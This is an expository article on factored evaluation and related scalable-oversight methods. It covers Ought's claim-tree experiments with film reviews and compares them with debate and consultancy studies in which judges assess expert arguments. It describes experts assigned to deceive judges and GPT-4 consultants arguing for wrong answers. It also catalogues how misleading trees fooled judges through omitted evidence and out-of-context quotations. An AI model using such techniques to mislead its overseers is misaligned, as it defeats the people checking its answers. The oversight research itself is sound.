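# Factored evaluation: judging a claim by checking its supporting argument one step at a time

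## What factored evaluation is and how its best-known experiment was set up

Factored evaluation is a procedure for judging a claim made by someone who knows more than the judge. An expert lays out the case for the claim as a tree of smaller claims and pieces of evidence. Several judges each check one small part of the tree without seeing the rest, and a fixed rule combines their judgments into a verdict on the whole. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, began testing the idea with human participants in 2019. Ought was motivated by AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Anyone who trains or consults a system more knowledgeable than themselves needs some way to tell a good answer from a merely convincing one.

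In a 2019 talk, Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's president and founder, used an everyday example to explain the difficulty. Someone who wears glasses is deciding whether to have laser eye surgery. Plenty of experts could help, but suppose they care only about the score or fee their answer earns. One advises against surgery because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. Another recommends it because the operation pays for itself over ten years. The two answers look equally good to a layperson. Waiting to see how things turn out is a poor test, since the results of many decisions arrive years later and are hard to interpret even then. Checking the expert's whole argument is hardly better, because the expert knows things the layperson does not.

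The layperson can judge much smaller questions. For example, most people could pick the better of two summaries of the factors that a recent clinical trial mentions, if they also had the trial itself. Stuhlmüller proposed connecting the big question to small ones like this through a series of intermediate questions, so that no one ever has to judge more than they can understand.

### A claim tree and its parts

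The vocabulary is easiest to learn from an example. The following one, slightly simplified, comes from Ought's work on film reviews and is about a film that had been banned in China.

- Root claim: the reviewer is glad that the film's political statement reached a global audience despite the ban.
  - Sub-claim: the reviewer emphasises the film's political statements about Chinese history.
  - Sub-claim: the reviewer emphasises the film's criticism of Chinese Communism.
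  - Sub-claim: the reviewer describes the film's politically charged reception.
  - Sub-claim: the reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

The expert is the person or model who has read the review and built the tree of claims. The judge, also a person or model, has not read the review and has to give a verdict. The root claim is the statement whose truth is in question, and a sub-claim is a smaller statement that the expert offers in support of the one above it. Short quotations from the review appear under each sub-claim.

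A step is one inference, made up of a claim and whatever is directly below it in the tree. This tree has five steps, one from the four sub-claims to the root claim and one from quotations to each sub-claim. Depth is the number of levels of support below the root claim, which is 2 here. In a depth-1 tree, quotations would support the root claim directly, and a depth-0 tree is the root claim alone. Width is the number of sub-claims directly below a claim, which is four here.

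The judge of the top step does not ask whether the four sub-claims are true. That judge takes them as given and asks only whether they make the root claim likely. Whether the quotations bear out a sub-claim is a matter for other judges. This division is what allows people to work on the tree in isolation from each other. It also explains why the procedure might catch a falsehood. The root claim above is in fact false: what the reviewer was excited to see spread was the film's artistic treatment of history, and its political statements had nothing to do with it. If a root claim is false, the support for it ought to break somewhere, either where a quotation fails to establish a sub-claim or where the sub-claims, even if all true, fail to establish the root. (With uncertain evidence this holds only roughly, since several small doubts can add up to a large one without any single step looking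 bad.)

To score the procedure, Ought treated the opinion of the expert who had read the full text as the truth. The judges can then go wrong by accepting a false root claim, a false positive, or by rejecting a true one, a false negative. With $TP$ for the number of true claims accepted, $FP$ for false positives and $FN$ for false negatives, the two measures that matter most are

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

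Precision is the share of accepted claims that are true, and recall is the share of true claims that the judges accept. If a batch contains twenty true claims and the judges accept ten claims, eight of them true, precision is 80% and recall is 40%. Ought wanted high precision first, then as much recall as possible, which makes sense for a method meant to stop persuasive falsehoods.

### From splitting the work to splitting the check

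Factored evaluation is a form of factored cognition, which Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines as breaking sophisticated learning and reasoning tasks into "many small and mostly independent tasks". People can use this approach to produce an answer, which Ought called factored generation, or to check an answer that somebody else has produced, which is factored evaluation. If the task is to list all the nouns in a sentence, participants in factored generation write the list, while participants in factored evaluation see two proposed answers, such as "dog" and "cat", and choose the better one.

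Ought started with generation. In late 2018 it ran seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people each, from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations. In all but one session, participants answered reading questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, by passing sub-questions to one another, usually with 90 seconds for each contribution. Questions that one person answers in five to ten minutes took a group at least one to two hours. The time limit made participants frantic, and Ought came to think that limiting the number of characters they could read and write was a better way to make them split the work into small pieces.

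Ought switched to evaluation in March 2019 and gave four reasons in a progress update that October. If experts can already produce good answers, it is wasteful to rebuild their ability out of tiny pieces. It is better to use the experts as they are, including machine-learning systems trained end to end, provided that someone can assess their answers. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. Any interesting task also needed an enormous tree of work, and the obvious remedy was to let well-informed participants answer whole branches directly and expand only the difficult ones. If adversaries who win by finding a failure choose which branches to expand, the result is already close to factored evaluation.

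The remaining reason was that factored evaluation can provide a reward for training. A human decomposition of a task shows what good behaviour looks like, but a learning system that cannot copy it exactly also needs a measure of how far off it is. A judgment from factored evaluation that one answer is better than another can serve directly as that measure.

The argument about training seems the most solid of these. The Sudoku comparison is weaker than it looks, because no rules settle what a critic thought of an album the way they settle whether a completed grid is correct. If such rules existed, there would be little need to split up the check. Ought did not regard the switch as final, and expected deployed systems to combine generation and evaluation or to use some other approach.

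### The 2019 game

Ought's first evaluation experiments were a game. A judge faced a question about a text, such as what a reviewer for the music site Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, far too few to cover the review. Two experts, one honest and one malicious, could read all of it, and each proposed an answer. The judge had to work out which answer was the honest one. Neither expert could lie about a quotation or its position in the text, so quotations were the only thing the judge could rely on. The judge could ask the experts at most six questions before deciding.

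Under the instructions Stuhlmüller described, the honest expert had to read the article and be as accurate and helpful as possible. The malicious expert had to find an answer that seemed plausible but would be clearly wrong to anyone who read the whole article, and won if the judge chose it. The honest expert had no matching reward at that stage, and Ought relied on participants to do the right thing.

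Recursion made this factored evaluation rather than just a cross-examination. Each question from the judge started a new game. Both experts answered it, and a different judge, under the same limits, had to decide which answer was honest, asking further questions if necessary. For the process to end, some judge had to choose without asking anything.

Stuhlmüller's demonstration used a Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk, a British plan in the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of wood pulp and ice. One answer to whether the plan could have worked was that fundamental problems ruled it out, and the other was that it might have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. A judge who has never heard of the project cannot choose between them, so the judge asks for the best argument and learns that the television programme *MythBusters* had built a boat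 out of pykrete. One expert calls this argument strong, and the other says that there are claims which refute it. The next questions are whether such a claim would refute the argument if it were true, and then whether it is true. At the last step, a judge needs no knowledge of naval engineering to compare two quotations about whether the programme's makers thought the method would work at full scale. In one quotation the makers find that pykrete is bulletproof, and in the other they build a small boat but doubt that anyone could build an aircraft carrier that way.

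Actual play was less tidy than the demonstration. In October 2019, Ought said it had not yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably on reading comprehension. Showing this would require judges to pick the honest answer consistently, even against a very strong malicious expert. Ought had expected good questioning strategies to emerge as participants played to win, but many of the strategies that emerged were too closely fitted to Pitchfork reviews and the rules of the game. Skilled participants still made careless mistakes. The trees grew large here too, despite the hope that evaluation would avoid this. After more than two months, one tree still had no answer at its root, although 22 people had worked on 195 assignments arising from 42 sub-questions.

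Ought therefore decided to devise strategies in house and test them on small trees first. One strategy already on its list was to have the experts start by writing a complete hierarchical argument for each answer, in a standard format, and then to check the arguments. The next experiment looks much like that strategy without the interactive questioning.

### The January 2020 experiment

William Saunders and five colleagues at Ought published the experiment in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. It remains the most detailed public test of factored evaluation with people. Evans (2020) notes in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* that it involved only human participants, with no machine learning.

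For each trial, Ought drew a random film review by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert, an Ought employee, read the whole review and wrote a root claim, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The claim could be true or false, but the expert had to be at least 90% sure which. The same expert then built a tree of sub-claims and quotations to support the root claim, even if it was false. A second expert, who had also read the review, added rebuttals using only further quotations. A rebuttal might show that the text does not support the root claim or a sub-claim, or that a supporting quotation is out of context.

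Each tree had three versions. At depth 0, the judge saw only the root claim, which tested whether people could guess the truth without any argument. At depth 1, the judge also saw quotations for and against the claim. Depth 2 added sub-claims between the root claim and the quotations, and different participants judged different steps. Some saw the root claim, the sub-claims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the root claim was if all the sub-claims were true. Others saw a single sub-claim with its quotations and rebuttals, and estimated how likely it was given that evidence. All estimates ran from 0% to 100%, and each judge also wrote a short explanation. A tree counted as valid only if the combined estimate for every step was high enough.

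Ought built 51 trees about 51 reviews and analysed the 49 in which every step was judged by at least four people. The root claim was true in 24 of these and false in 25. The 2,722 judgments divide as follows.

| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| Steps | 49 | 49 | 207 |
| Judgments | 826 | 344 | 1,552 |
| Judgments per step | 16.9 | 7.0 | 7.5 |

Ought printed 18.86 judgments per step for depth 0, but 826 divided by 49 is 16.9, so 18.86 is probably a mistake. Every depth-2 tree has exactly one step from sub-claims to root claim. The other 158 steps lead from quotations to sub-claims, so the trees are small, with an average width of a little over three.

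At depth 1, judges saw up to 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 of rebuttal, from reviews that could run to about 5,000 characters. At depth 2, judges of the top step saw up to 400 characters of sub-claims and 200 of rebuttal. Any comparison between the two depths has to allow for this difference, although some of the extra text was standard wording that carried no information.

The judges were also not completely isolated. The pool of participants was small enough that many people judged several steps of the same tree, and someone who remembers one step may judge the next differently. Ought avoided such assignments where it could, asked participants whether they had seen related material, and discarded the judgments of those who said yes. Nobody saw both the depth-1 and the depth-2 version of a tree. These precautions depend partly on people noticing and reporting that they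 have seen related material. Software judges avoid the problem if each starts from a blank context. *Theoria* (2026), a system for checking informal mathematical reasoning, uses separate model judges for different kinds of step. For example, one recomputes calculations from scratch, and another verifies that a citation exists and applies.

### How debate differs

Debate is the method most similar to factored evaluation, and people easily confuse the two. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game in which two AI agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most useful true information. Saunders and his colleagues wrote that the main difference is how much the judge sees, since a debate judge usually looks at the entire debate, while each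 judge in their method looked at one step.

An example from Irving and colleagues illustrates the difference between judging a whole debate and checking one step at a time. Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion may change with every statement, and the judge follows the argument to its end before deciding. Under factored evaluation, one person might check whether a missing passport would rule out Bali. Another, who would not need to know about the holiday, might check whether the expedited service really takes two weeks.

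A debate judge can notice that an agent's fifth statement contradicts its first, but a judge in factored evaluation sees only one step and cannot notice a conflict with another part of the tree. However, a longer debate gives its one judge more to read, while a larger tree requires more judges without giving any of them more to read. Debate keeps the reading short by having the agents pursue a single line of argument through the tree of possible arguments, whereas Ought collected judgments on all 207 steps.

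The boundary between factored evaluation and debate is not sharp, though. Irving and colleagues also considered a debate of 100 statements whose judge can follow only three at a time. In theory such a debate keeps its power, but they worried that people would find judging this way unnatural and make more mistakes. Ought's 2019 game mixed the two approaches, with opposing experts as in debate and a separate judge for each question. Ought also departed from debate by telling one expert to deceive. In the game that Irving and colleagues ultimately had in mind, both agents choose what to argue for and may give the same answer. Their own first experiment, however, also assigned one player to lie, while the judge tried to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels.

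## Choosing the claim and testing a judge who sees nothing else

Suppose judges who see claim trees reach the right verdict 70% of the time. If they would do just as well by reading only the root claims, the trees add nothing to their accuracy. An experimenter therefore needs a set of root claims already known to be true or false, and a trial in which judges see only those claims.

### Settling which claims are true

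Ought requires the expert to be at least 90% sure about a root claim. This excludes many claims on which careful readers would disagree, but the expert can still be wrong. If experts who are 90% sure are right 90% of the time, about five of the 49 labels could be wrong, and a flawless judge would agree with only about 90% of the labels.

Ought reviewed the 21 trees that its judges got wrong under one scoring rule and found a doubtful root claim in eight of them. In three cases the claim labeled false was not necessarily false, and in five it was unclear whether the claim labeled true was actually true. Some of these judges may have been right and the label wrong. Ought suggested having several people review each root claim before anyone builds a tree for it.

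Several debate studies have used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset whose questions were tested on several readers. Many of the questions are about science-fiction stories of several thousand words, and each has four possible answers. The hard part of the dataset contains only questions that most readers with 45 seconds to look at the text got wrong and every reader without a time limit got right. The untimed readers' answers establish which option is correct, and the timed readers' mistakes show that a quick look at the text is not enough to find it. Experimenters usually give the judge two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one.

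Even these labels are imperfect. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, asked debaters who had read the stories to rate the official answers after each debate. The debaters called the official answer totally ambiguous in 10% of cases and leaned towards calling it wrong in another 3%. From these ratings, the researchers estimated that a judge could expect an accuracy of about 92.5% at best.

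Another problem with Ought's experiment was that the same employee wrote both the root claim and the tree. The employee knew what the experiment was for and was told to pick claims that depth-2 trees would support best. The trees were small, so the claims had to stay close to the text. Ought concluded that its results might not apply to a broad set of claims, and recommended choosing root claims separately from building trees. The QuALITY questions meet that condition, since people wrote them as a reading test before anyone argued about the answers. The 90% rule also leaves out borderline claims, which are often the ones a real user would most want help with, and adding reviewers would not fix this.

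Choosing false claims takes as much care as choosing true ones. Anyone can reject an absurd claim about a film review without looking at the evidence, so every method would look good on a batch of absurd claims. The false claim about the banned film is a better test because it sounds plausible to anyone who has not read the review.

### How Ought's judges did with the bare claim

At depth 0, the median credence of Ought's participants was 50% for true root claims and 50% for false ones. When they separately had to pick "true" or "false", they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly.

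That is 39%, which looks worse than guessing. But somebody who tossed a coin for each of 51 claims would often do this badly. The probability of a result at least as far from half in either direction is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{20}\binom{51}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{51}\approx 0.16,$$

so about one coin-tosser in six would land this far out. A 95% confidence interval for the participants' underlying accuracy runs from about 27% to 53%. The test therefore cannot distinguish guessing from a slight tendency to be fooled, but it does make it unlikely that people could spot the true claims 60% or 70% of the time.

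The forced choice adds information that the credences don't, because someone who feels unsure and writes 50% may still choose correctly more often than not. A person can also be confident and do no better than chance. Ought's participants were uncertain and guessed no better than chance.

A judge with no information can still produce an impressive precision figure. Ought later tuned its rule for turning several people's credences into a verdict, separately for each depth and after seeing the data. The tuned rule at depth 0 accepted two claims, both true, which makes precision 100%. It also missed the other 23 true claims, so recall was 8%. Anyone who drew two claims at random from this batch of 25 true and 26 false ones would get two true ones with probability

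$$\frac{25}{51}\times\frac{24}{50}\approx 0.24.$$

A precision of 100% is therefore weak evidence when it is based on so few accepted claims, and even weaker when someone searched for the rule that produced it.

### Why equally plausible claims leave the judge guessing

Bayes' rule explains the chance result. Let $T$ mean that the root claim is true, $F$ that it is false, and $w$ its wording, which is all that a depth-0 judge can go on. In terms of odds, the rule is

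$$\frac{P(T\mid w)}{P(F\mid w)}=\frac{P(T)}{P(F)}\times\frac{P(w\mid T)}{P(w\mid F)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the base rate, written as the number of true claims in the batch per false claim. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often such wording occurs among true claims as among false ones. If experts write true and false claims that are equally plausible, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the judge has only the base rate to use.

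For example, take a batch of 50 true and 50 false claims, some of which contain the word "despite". If the word occurs in 20 of the true claims and 20 of the false ones, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{20/50}{20/50}=1.$$

The odds stay at 1 to 1, so a judge who notices the word should still give the claim a 50% chance of being true.

Now suppose that the word occurs in 20 of the true claims but only 10 of the false ones. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds become 2 to 1, and a claim containing "despite" has a 67% chance of being true. The word is missing from 30 true claims and 40 false ones, so a claim without it has a 43% chance of being true. A judge who accepts every claim with the word and rejects the rest will be right about $20+40=60$ claims out of 100, without knowing anything about the films.

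In Ought's batch, a likelihood ratio of 1 would leave the judge with odds of 25 to 26, or a 49% chance that any given claim is true. The observed median of 50% is close to this, but it doesn't show that the participants reasoned this way, because people with no idea tend to write 50% anyway. The ratio can also fall below 1. An expert who works hard to make false claims attractive may make them seem more plausible than the true ones, and judges who trust their sense of what is plausible will then do worse than chance. Getting 20 of 51 claims right could be a mild case of this, but with so few claims it could also be bad luck.

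The experimenter therefore builds chance accuracy at depth 0 into the batch, so it is not evidence that people can never judge a claim without support. If the wording gives judges no clue, any accuracy they gain at greater depth must come from the material under the claim, including the rebuttals. Ought found such gains in some settings.

That still does not mean that the judges followed the argument. They might notice that trees for false claims look clumsier, and Ought itself warned that untrained experts might be worse at supporting false claims than true ones. Michael and colleagues saw something similar with GPT-4 as a consultant, a single expert who argues for one answer with no opponent. Human judges reached the right answer 87% of the time when the model argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one. The researchers guessed that the model gave itself away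 by lying badly, while an honest consultant had no equally clear way to show that it was honest. If so, the judges were relying on how the consultant performed, and a better liar would not have given them that clue.

### What helps a judge who sees only the claim

Background knowledge is the most obvious source of help. A participant who has seen a film already has some idea what a critic might have thought of it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models probably know many of the facts behind BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, so a judge may not need the article. Fiction is safer because general knowledge does not include the plot of an obscure short story.

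A judge who has read a work of fiction may be able to judge claims about it without seeing an argument. Michael and colleagues noted that the stories in QuALITY come from public-domain texts and are probably in GPT-4's training data. This did not matter in their experiment, where all the judges were human and GPT-4 served only as an expert with full access to the text, but it would matter if a model were the judge. Ebert's film reviews raise the same problem because they are easy to find online. A bare-claim result therefore applies only to the judge and batch of claims tested, and the test has to be repeated for each new model.

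A claim's wording can help a judge guess whether it is true in more ways than through a single word like "despite". True claims may be longer or more specific because their writers were describing something real, and false ones may be vaguer or more sweeping. Judges who receive feedback after each verdict may learn these patterns. An experimenter can look for differences in length and vocabulary, but a forced choice between the bare claims checks for all such cues at once.

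Unbalanced classes raise a judge's accuracy even when the wording gives no clue. If 80% of a batch is true, a judge who accepts everything scores 80%. Kenton and colleagues encountered this problem with consultants who argued for the answer they themselves believed. On questions about an article that the judge could not see, the consultant's choice was correct 88% of the time, so a judge who always agreed would score 88%. Judges were more accurate with such a consultant than in a comparable debate, but they were much worse at noticing when the consultant had chosen wrongly, which is what a supervisor most needs to notice. Splitting the results by whether the consultant was right exposes the problem, as does using a balanced batch like Ought's.

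### The same test in debate

In several studies of debate, an expert reads a story, and a judge who has not read it must choose between two answers. The studies date from 2022 to 2024, and later models are far more capable, so the figures do not show what models can do now. The designs are still useful for seeing how much the starting point matters.

In the earliest experiment, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) let each judge see the source text, a passage of about 5,000 words, for 90 seconds (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*). Some judges had only the passage, some also had quotations that a writer had selected for each answer, and some had the passage, the quotations and a short argument for each answer. Accuracy with the passage alone was between 62.5% and 70.2%, depending on how the researchers had picked the wrong answer. Quotations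 raised it to between 72.3% and 74.0%. Adding the arguments lowered it slightly, to between 67.7% and 71.7%. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, nearly a quarter said they mistrusted and ignored the arguments.

A second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), tested whether arguments would help if judges also read counter-arguments. Judges had up to five minutes for each judgment and could abstain. They were right 74.8% of the time with the passage and quotations, 72.8% with arguments as well, and 72.2% after also reading the counter-arguments. The differences were not statistically significant.

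Neither experiment had a consultancy condition or tested a judge without the passage. Both compared arguments with a quick search of the source by people who were already right about two thirds to three quarters of the time. Their negative titles are accurate about that comparison, but the experiments do not settle whether debate helps a judge who cannot see the source.

Michael and colleagues hid the text from the judge, who saw only the experts' arguments and short quotations that software had verified as genuine. The experts were mostly members of New York University's debating team. In a debate, two experts defended different answers. In a consultancy, one expert defended an answer that was wrong half of the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a difference that is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 replaced the human experts,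 judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Judges had to state their credence before the experts began, but no separate trial tested them on the question alone. Their initial credence was between 45% and 55% in 91% of the debates. Like Ought's median of 50%, this shows that the judges felt unsure, but it doesn't show how often they would have been right if forced to choose.

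The scoring rule in this experiment gives another way of comparing the judges with someone who knows nothing. A judge's score was

$$S=\log_2(p^{*})-0.05\,t,$$

where $p^{*}$ is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge asked to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores $\log_2(0.5)=-1$. The average score was −0.89 in debates between people, which beats that, and −1.24 in consultancies with people, which does not. Both conditions with GPT-4 also came out below −1. So the judges of human consultancies were right 74% of the time and would still have scored better by admitting ignorance at the outset. The charge for extra rounds explains only about 0.2 of their score. Most of the rest comes from confident mistakes, since giving 95% to the wrong answer scores −4.3. Accuracy ignores the difference between a hesitant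 mistake and a confident one, and someone about to act on the verdict cannot.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) was the first of these studies to include a proper bare-question trial. Its experts were language models that had the story and could present verified quotations to the judges, who were people or models without the story. All the percentages in the table are the share of questions that judges got right.

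| Study | Experts | Judges | Question alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The model judges' 48% is as close to guessing as Ought's result was. It also suggests that the models did not remember the stories from their training data, because a model that did should have scored higher. Since these judges started at chance, nearly all of their later accuracy must come from the experts.

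The human figure of 60% is harder to interpret. It comes from a later trial with 24 questions. None of them came from the main test of 47 questions, because nobody could judge the same question twice. The trial collected 480 judgments, but people often make the same choice on the same question, so the small number of questions limits the precision of the estimate. In the worst case, where everyone agrees on every question, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.6\times0.4/24}$, or ten percentage points. The people may have been guessing, or they may have had some sense of how science-fiction stories usually go. Debate improved greatly on the bare question in either case, by 28 points if the 60% is right and by 38 points if the true figure is 50%.

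Khan and colleagues also used the bare-question result to calculate how much of the judge's handicap a method removes. They call the measure the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{accuracy with the method}-\text{accuracy with the question alone}}{\text{accuracy with the full text}-\text{accuracy with the question alone}}.$$

A model judge with the full story was right 92.5% of the time. Debate therefore recovered about $(76-48)/(92.5-48)$, or 63%, of the gap between judging from the bare question and judging with the full story, and consultancy recovered about 13%. On a larger set of 400 questions, the reported figure for debate was 60%. Consultancy's 54% accuracy would be hard to interpret without the bare-question trial, which shows that a consultant who was wrong half of the time raised model judges' accuracy only slightly, from 48%.

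Much of the gain from debate seems to have come from the quotations. Khan and colleagues found that model judges were less accurate with the arguments alone than with both arguments and quotations, and most accurate with the quotations alone. In Parrish and colleagues' first experiment, which tested people, quotations also helped and adding arguments to them did not. A hidden-passage study can thus show a large gain from debate even if the arguing contributes little, because the experts also quote text that the judge can't otherwise see.

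### When the judge already has the evidence

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the gain remains when no text is hidden from the judge. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the experts had an article that the judge did not. In five, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge and experts saw the same question. One set combined text with images that everyone could see. The experts were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a much weaker model, to Gemini 1.5 Pro.

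The results of Khan and colleagues held up when the article was hidden from the judge. Every judge except Gemma 7B did better with debate than with the question alone. Giving judges the article worked better still, even for weak judges.

When there was no hidden article, debate lost most of its advantage over the judge answering alone. On the five text-only sets, debate gave GPT-3.5 a small but significant improvement (p = 0.037), while the difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro was not significant (p = 0.1). Kenton and colleagues regard these two middle judges as the most informative, because one was strong enough to follow a debate and both were weaker than the experts. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, did better answering alone. On the questions with images, the difference was again not significant (p = 0.11).

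Yet debate beat consultancy on both the text-only questions and those with a hidden article. The comparison with direct answering shows that debate did not actually help on both. A consultant who defends the wrong answer half the time can make a competent judge less accurate, so a method may beat consultancy only by doing less harm. The researchers say consultancy is probably a weak baseline.

Several things could explain the smaller gains. A judge who can already answer many of the questions has less to gain from any method. The experts also have no information that the judge lacks, so they can help only by reasoning better, and the judge then has to recognise good reasoning. Kenton and colleagues add that judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task for models, because developers train them largely to answer questions directly. They suggest that training the judges for this task might help.

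A small error analysis supports the point about recognising good reasoning. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their strongest judge had got wrong, 12 of them on artificial logic puzzles. In 11 of those 12, the judge had made a logical error. The losing expert had often correctly identified the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge had failed to use this.

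## Splitting the claim into sub-claims and evidence

A judge who cannot tell from its wording whether a root claim is true has to rely on what the expert puts under it. A good split meets two conditions. The sub-claims, if true, must establish the claim above them, and each must be easier to judge than that claim. With $R$ for the upper claim and $S_1,\dots,S_n$ for its sub-claims, the requirement that they establish it is

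$$P(R\mid S_1,\dots,S_n)\approx 1.$$

Logicians call this property sufficiency. There is no equally simple formula for whether a sub-claim is easier to check, because that depends on the judge as well as the claim.

It is easy to meet one condition while ignoring the other. If an expert supports "the reviewer admired the film" with "the reviewer thought highly of the film", the sub-claim is sufficient but no easier to judge. "The reviewer watched the film" is easy to check but establishes almost nothing. Small, plain sub-claims are also more likely to leave out part of the claim they support. One way to find such a gap is to look for a situation in which every sub-claim is true but the claim they support is false.

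How hard it is to avoid a gap depends on the claim. With a compound claim, such as "the film came out in 1994 and won two prizes", the expert only has to separate the parts and leave nothing out. "The reviewer admired the film" has no such parts, so the expert has to find reasons for it, and good reasons usually make a claim likely without guaranteeing it. A claim can still be true if one of the reasons given for it is false, but a compound claim is false if any of its parts is false. Ought's trees mostly consist of reasons, while automated fact-checking mostly involves splitting compound claims, so findings about fact-checking may not apply to Ought's trees.

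### Choices in building a tree

Smaller sub-claims are easier to judge, but the tree then needs more of them, which gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge is right about each sub-claim 95% of the time, mistakes are independent, and a correct verdict requires every judgment to be right. With four sub-claims, the chance that all four judgments are right is $0.95^4$, or 81%. Splitting each sub-claim in two gives eight, and this improves the odds only if accuracy on each rises above $\sqrt{0.95}$, or about 97.5%. The chance that all eight are right is 85% if accuracy is 98%, and 78% if it is 97%.

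The expert also has to choose evidence, which Ought limited to quotations from the review. A judge can trust a genuine quotation more than an expert's description of the text, but an expert can't easily use quotations to show that a review does *not* contain something. Because the expert picks the quotations, the judge of a false claim sees the passages that best support it. In automated fact-checking, the evidence usually comes from a search engine, which doesn't select evidence to favor one side but may return irrelevant pages.

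A person or a model can write the tree. Models split compound claims much as people do. *Factcheck-Bench*, a 2023 test set for automated fact-checkers, compares ChatGPT's splits of 277 sentences with those of human annotators. ChatGPT and the annotators produced the same number of claims, with very similar wording, for 211 sentences. For the other 66, ChatGPT produced more claims than the annotators in 48 and fewer in 18.

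Similar wording doesn't prove that either split is right, but a direct check of machine-made splits was also encouraging. *VetScore* (2026), a system for checking long answers to veterinary questions, included a manual review of 120 splits, which found problems in 11. Five changed the meaning slightly, three left part of the text unsplit, two contained a word such as "it" with nothing to refer to, and one contained an uninformative claim. Correcting them changed the affected scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 averaged over all 120 splits.

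### Where Ought's trees went wrong

Arguing for a claim from a few quotations proved much harder. To see why judges reached wrong verdicts, Ought examined the depth-2 trees that one scoring rule got wrong. The rule accepted a root claim only if the 25th percentile of the ratings for every step exceeded 50. Ought counted nine false root claims that the rule accepted and twelve true ones that it rejected. The published figures disagree by about one case. The precision of 0.60 and accuracy of 0.59 for this rule imply eight false acceptances, and the list of causes for the rejections covers only eleven trees.

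A tree can appear under more than one cause.

| Wrong verdict | Contributing cause | Trees |
|---|---|---|
| False claim accepted | Judges overlooked the absence of key evidence | 8 |
| False claim accepted | Overly complex steps | 8 |
| False claim accepted | Ambiguous or figurative evidence | 3 |
| False claim accepted | Root claim not necessarily false | 3 |
| False claim accepted | Poor choice of rebuttals | 2 |
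| True claim rejected | Ambiguous or indirect evidence | 6 |
| True claim rejected | Root claim not clearly true | 5 |
| True claim rejected | Too little clear evidence in the tree | 3 |
| True claim rejected | Ambiguous or poorly defined claim | 3 |
| True claim rejected | Overly specific sub-claims | 3 |

The two most common causes of false acceptances each violate one of the two conditions for a good split. A step that lacks key evidence is not sufficient, and a step that is too complex is not easy enough to judge. Seven trees had both problems, which makes sense because a gap is harder to see in a complicated step. But Ought assigned the causes after it knew which verdicts were wrong, and it did not analyse the trees that judges got right in the same way, so some of those may have had the same flaws. Ought also hadn't tested any of its proposed remedies.

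One false claim that judges accepted was that the reviewer of a film banned in China was glad the film's *political statement* was spreading. Three of the four sub-claims concern politics, and the fourth is only that the reviewer is excited that the *film* is spreading. All four could be true of a reviewer who, like this one, is excited about the film's artistry rather than its politics, but a reader easily combines them and concludes that the reviewer is excited about the spread of the politics.

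A better split would include the missing sub-claim that "what the reviewer is glad to see spread is the film's political statement". The step to the root claim would then be sound, and the falsehood would be in a sub-claim that no honest quotation supports. A judge who sees only that sub-claim and some irrelevant quotations has a fair chance of rejecting it. In the expert's tree, the judge of the top step had to notice that the sub-claim was missing. The opposing expert could not point this out, because rebuttals had to be quotations and no sentence in the review states the flaw.

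Another false claim, which Ought simplified for publication, was that "the film features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". Both come from the review, and a judge who sees nothing else will naturally think of teenagers. Other remarks in the review, such as a mention that one activist is a college graduate, make clear that the reviewer meant immature adults in their twenties.

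With $S$ for the claim, $q$ for the quotation and $t$ for the full text of the review, Ought described this pattern as

$$P(S\mid q)>0.6,\qquad P(S\mid q,t)<0.1.$$

The claim is likely given the quotation alone, but very unlikely given the full review. Sometimes a rebuttal of about 300 characters would correct the impression, but only 200 are allowed. In other cases, the relevant remarks are scattered throughout the review.

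An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that the supporting quotations bring a judge to 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. The review contains five independent remarks, each three times as likely to appear if the activists are adults as if they are at school. A judge who sees one of them in the rebuttal moves to odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, and still accepts the claim. Somebody who reads all five ends up with odds of

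$$\frac{9}{3^5}=\frac{1}{27},$$

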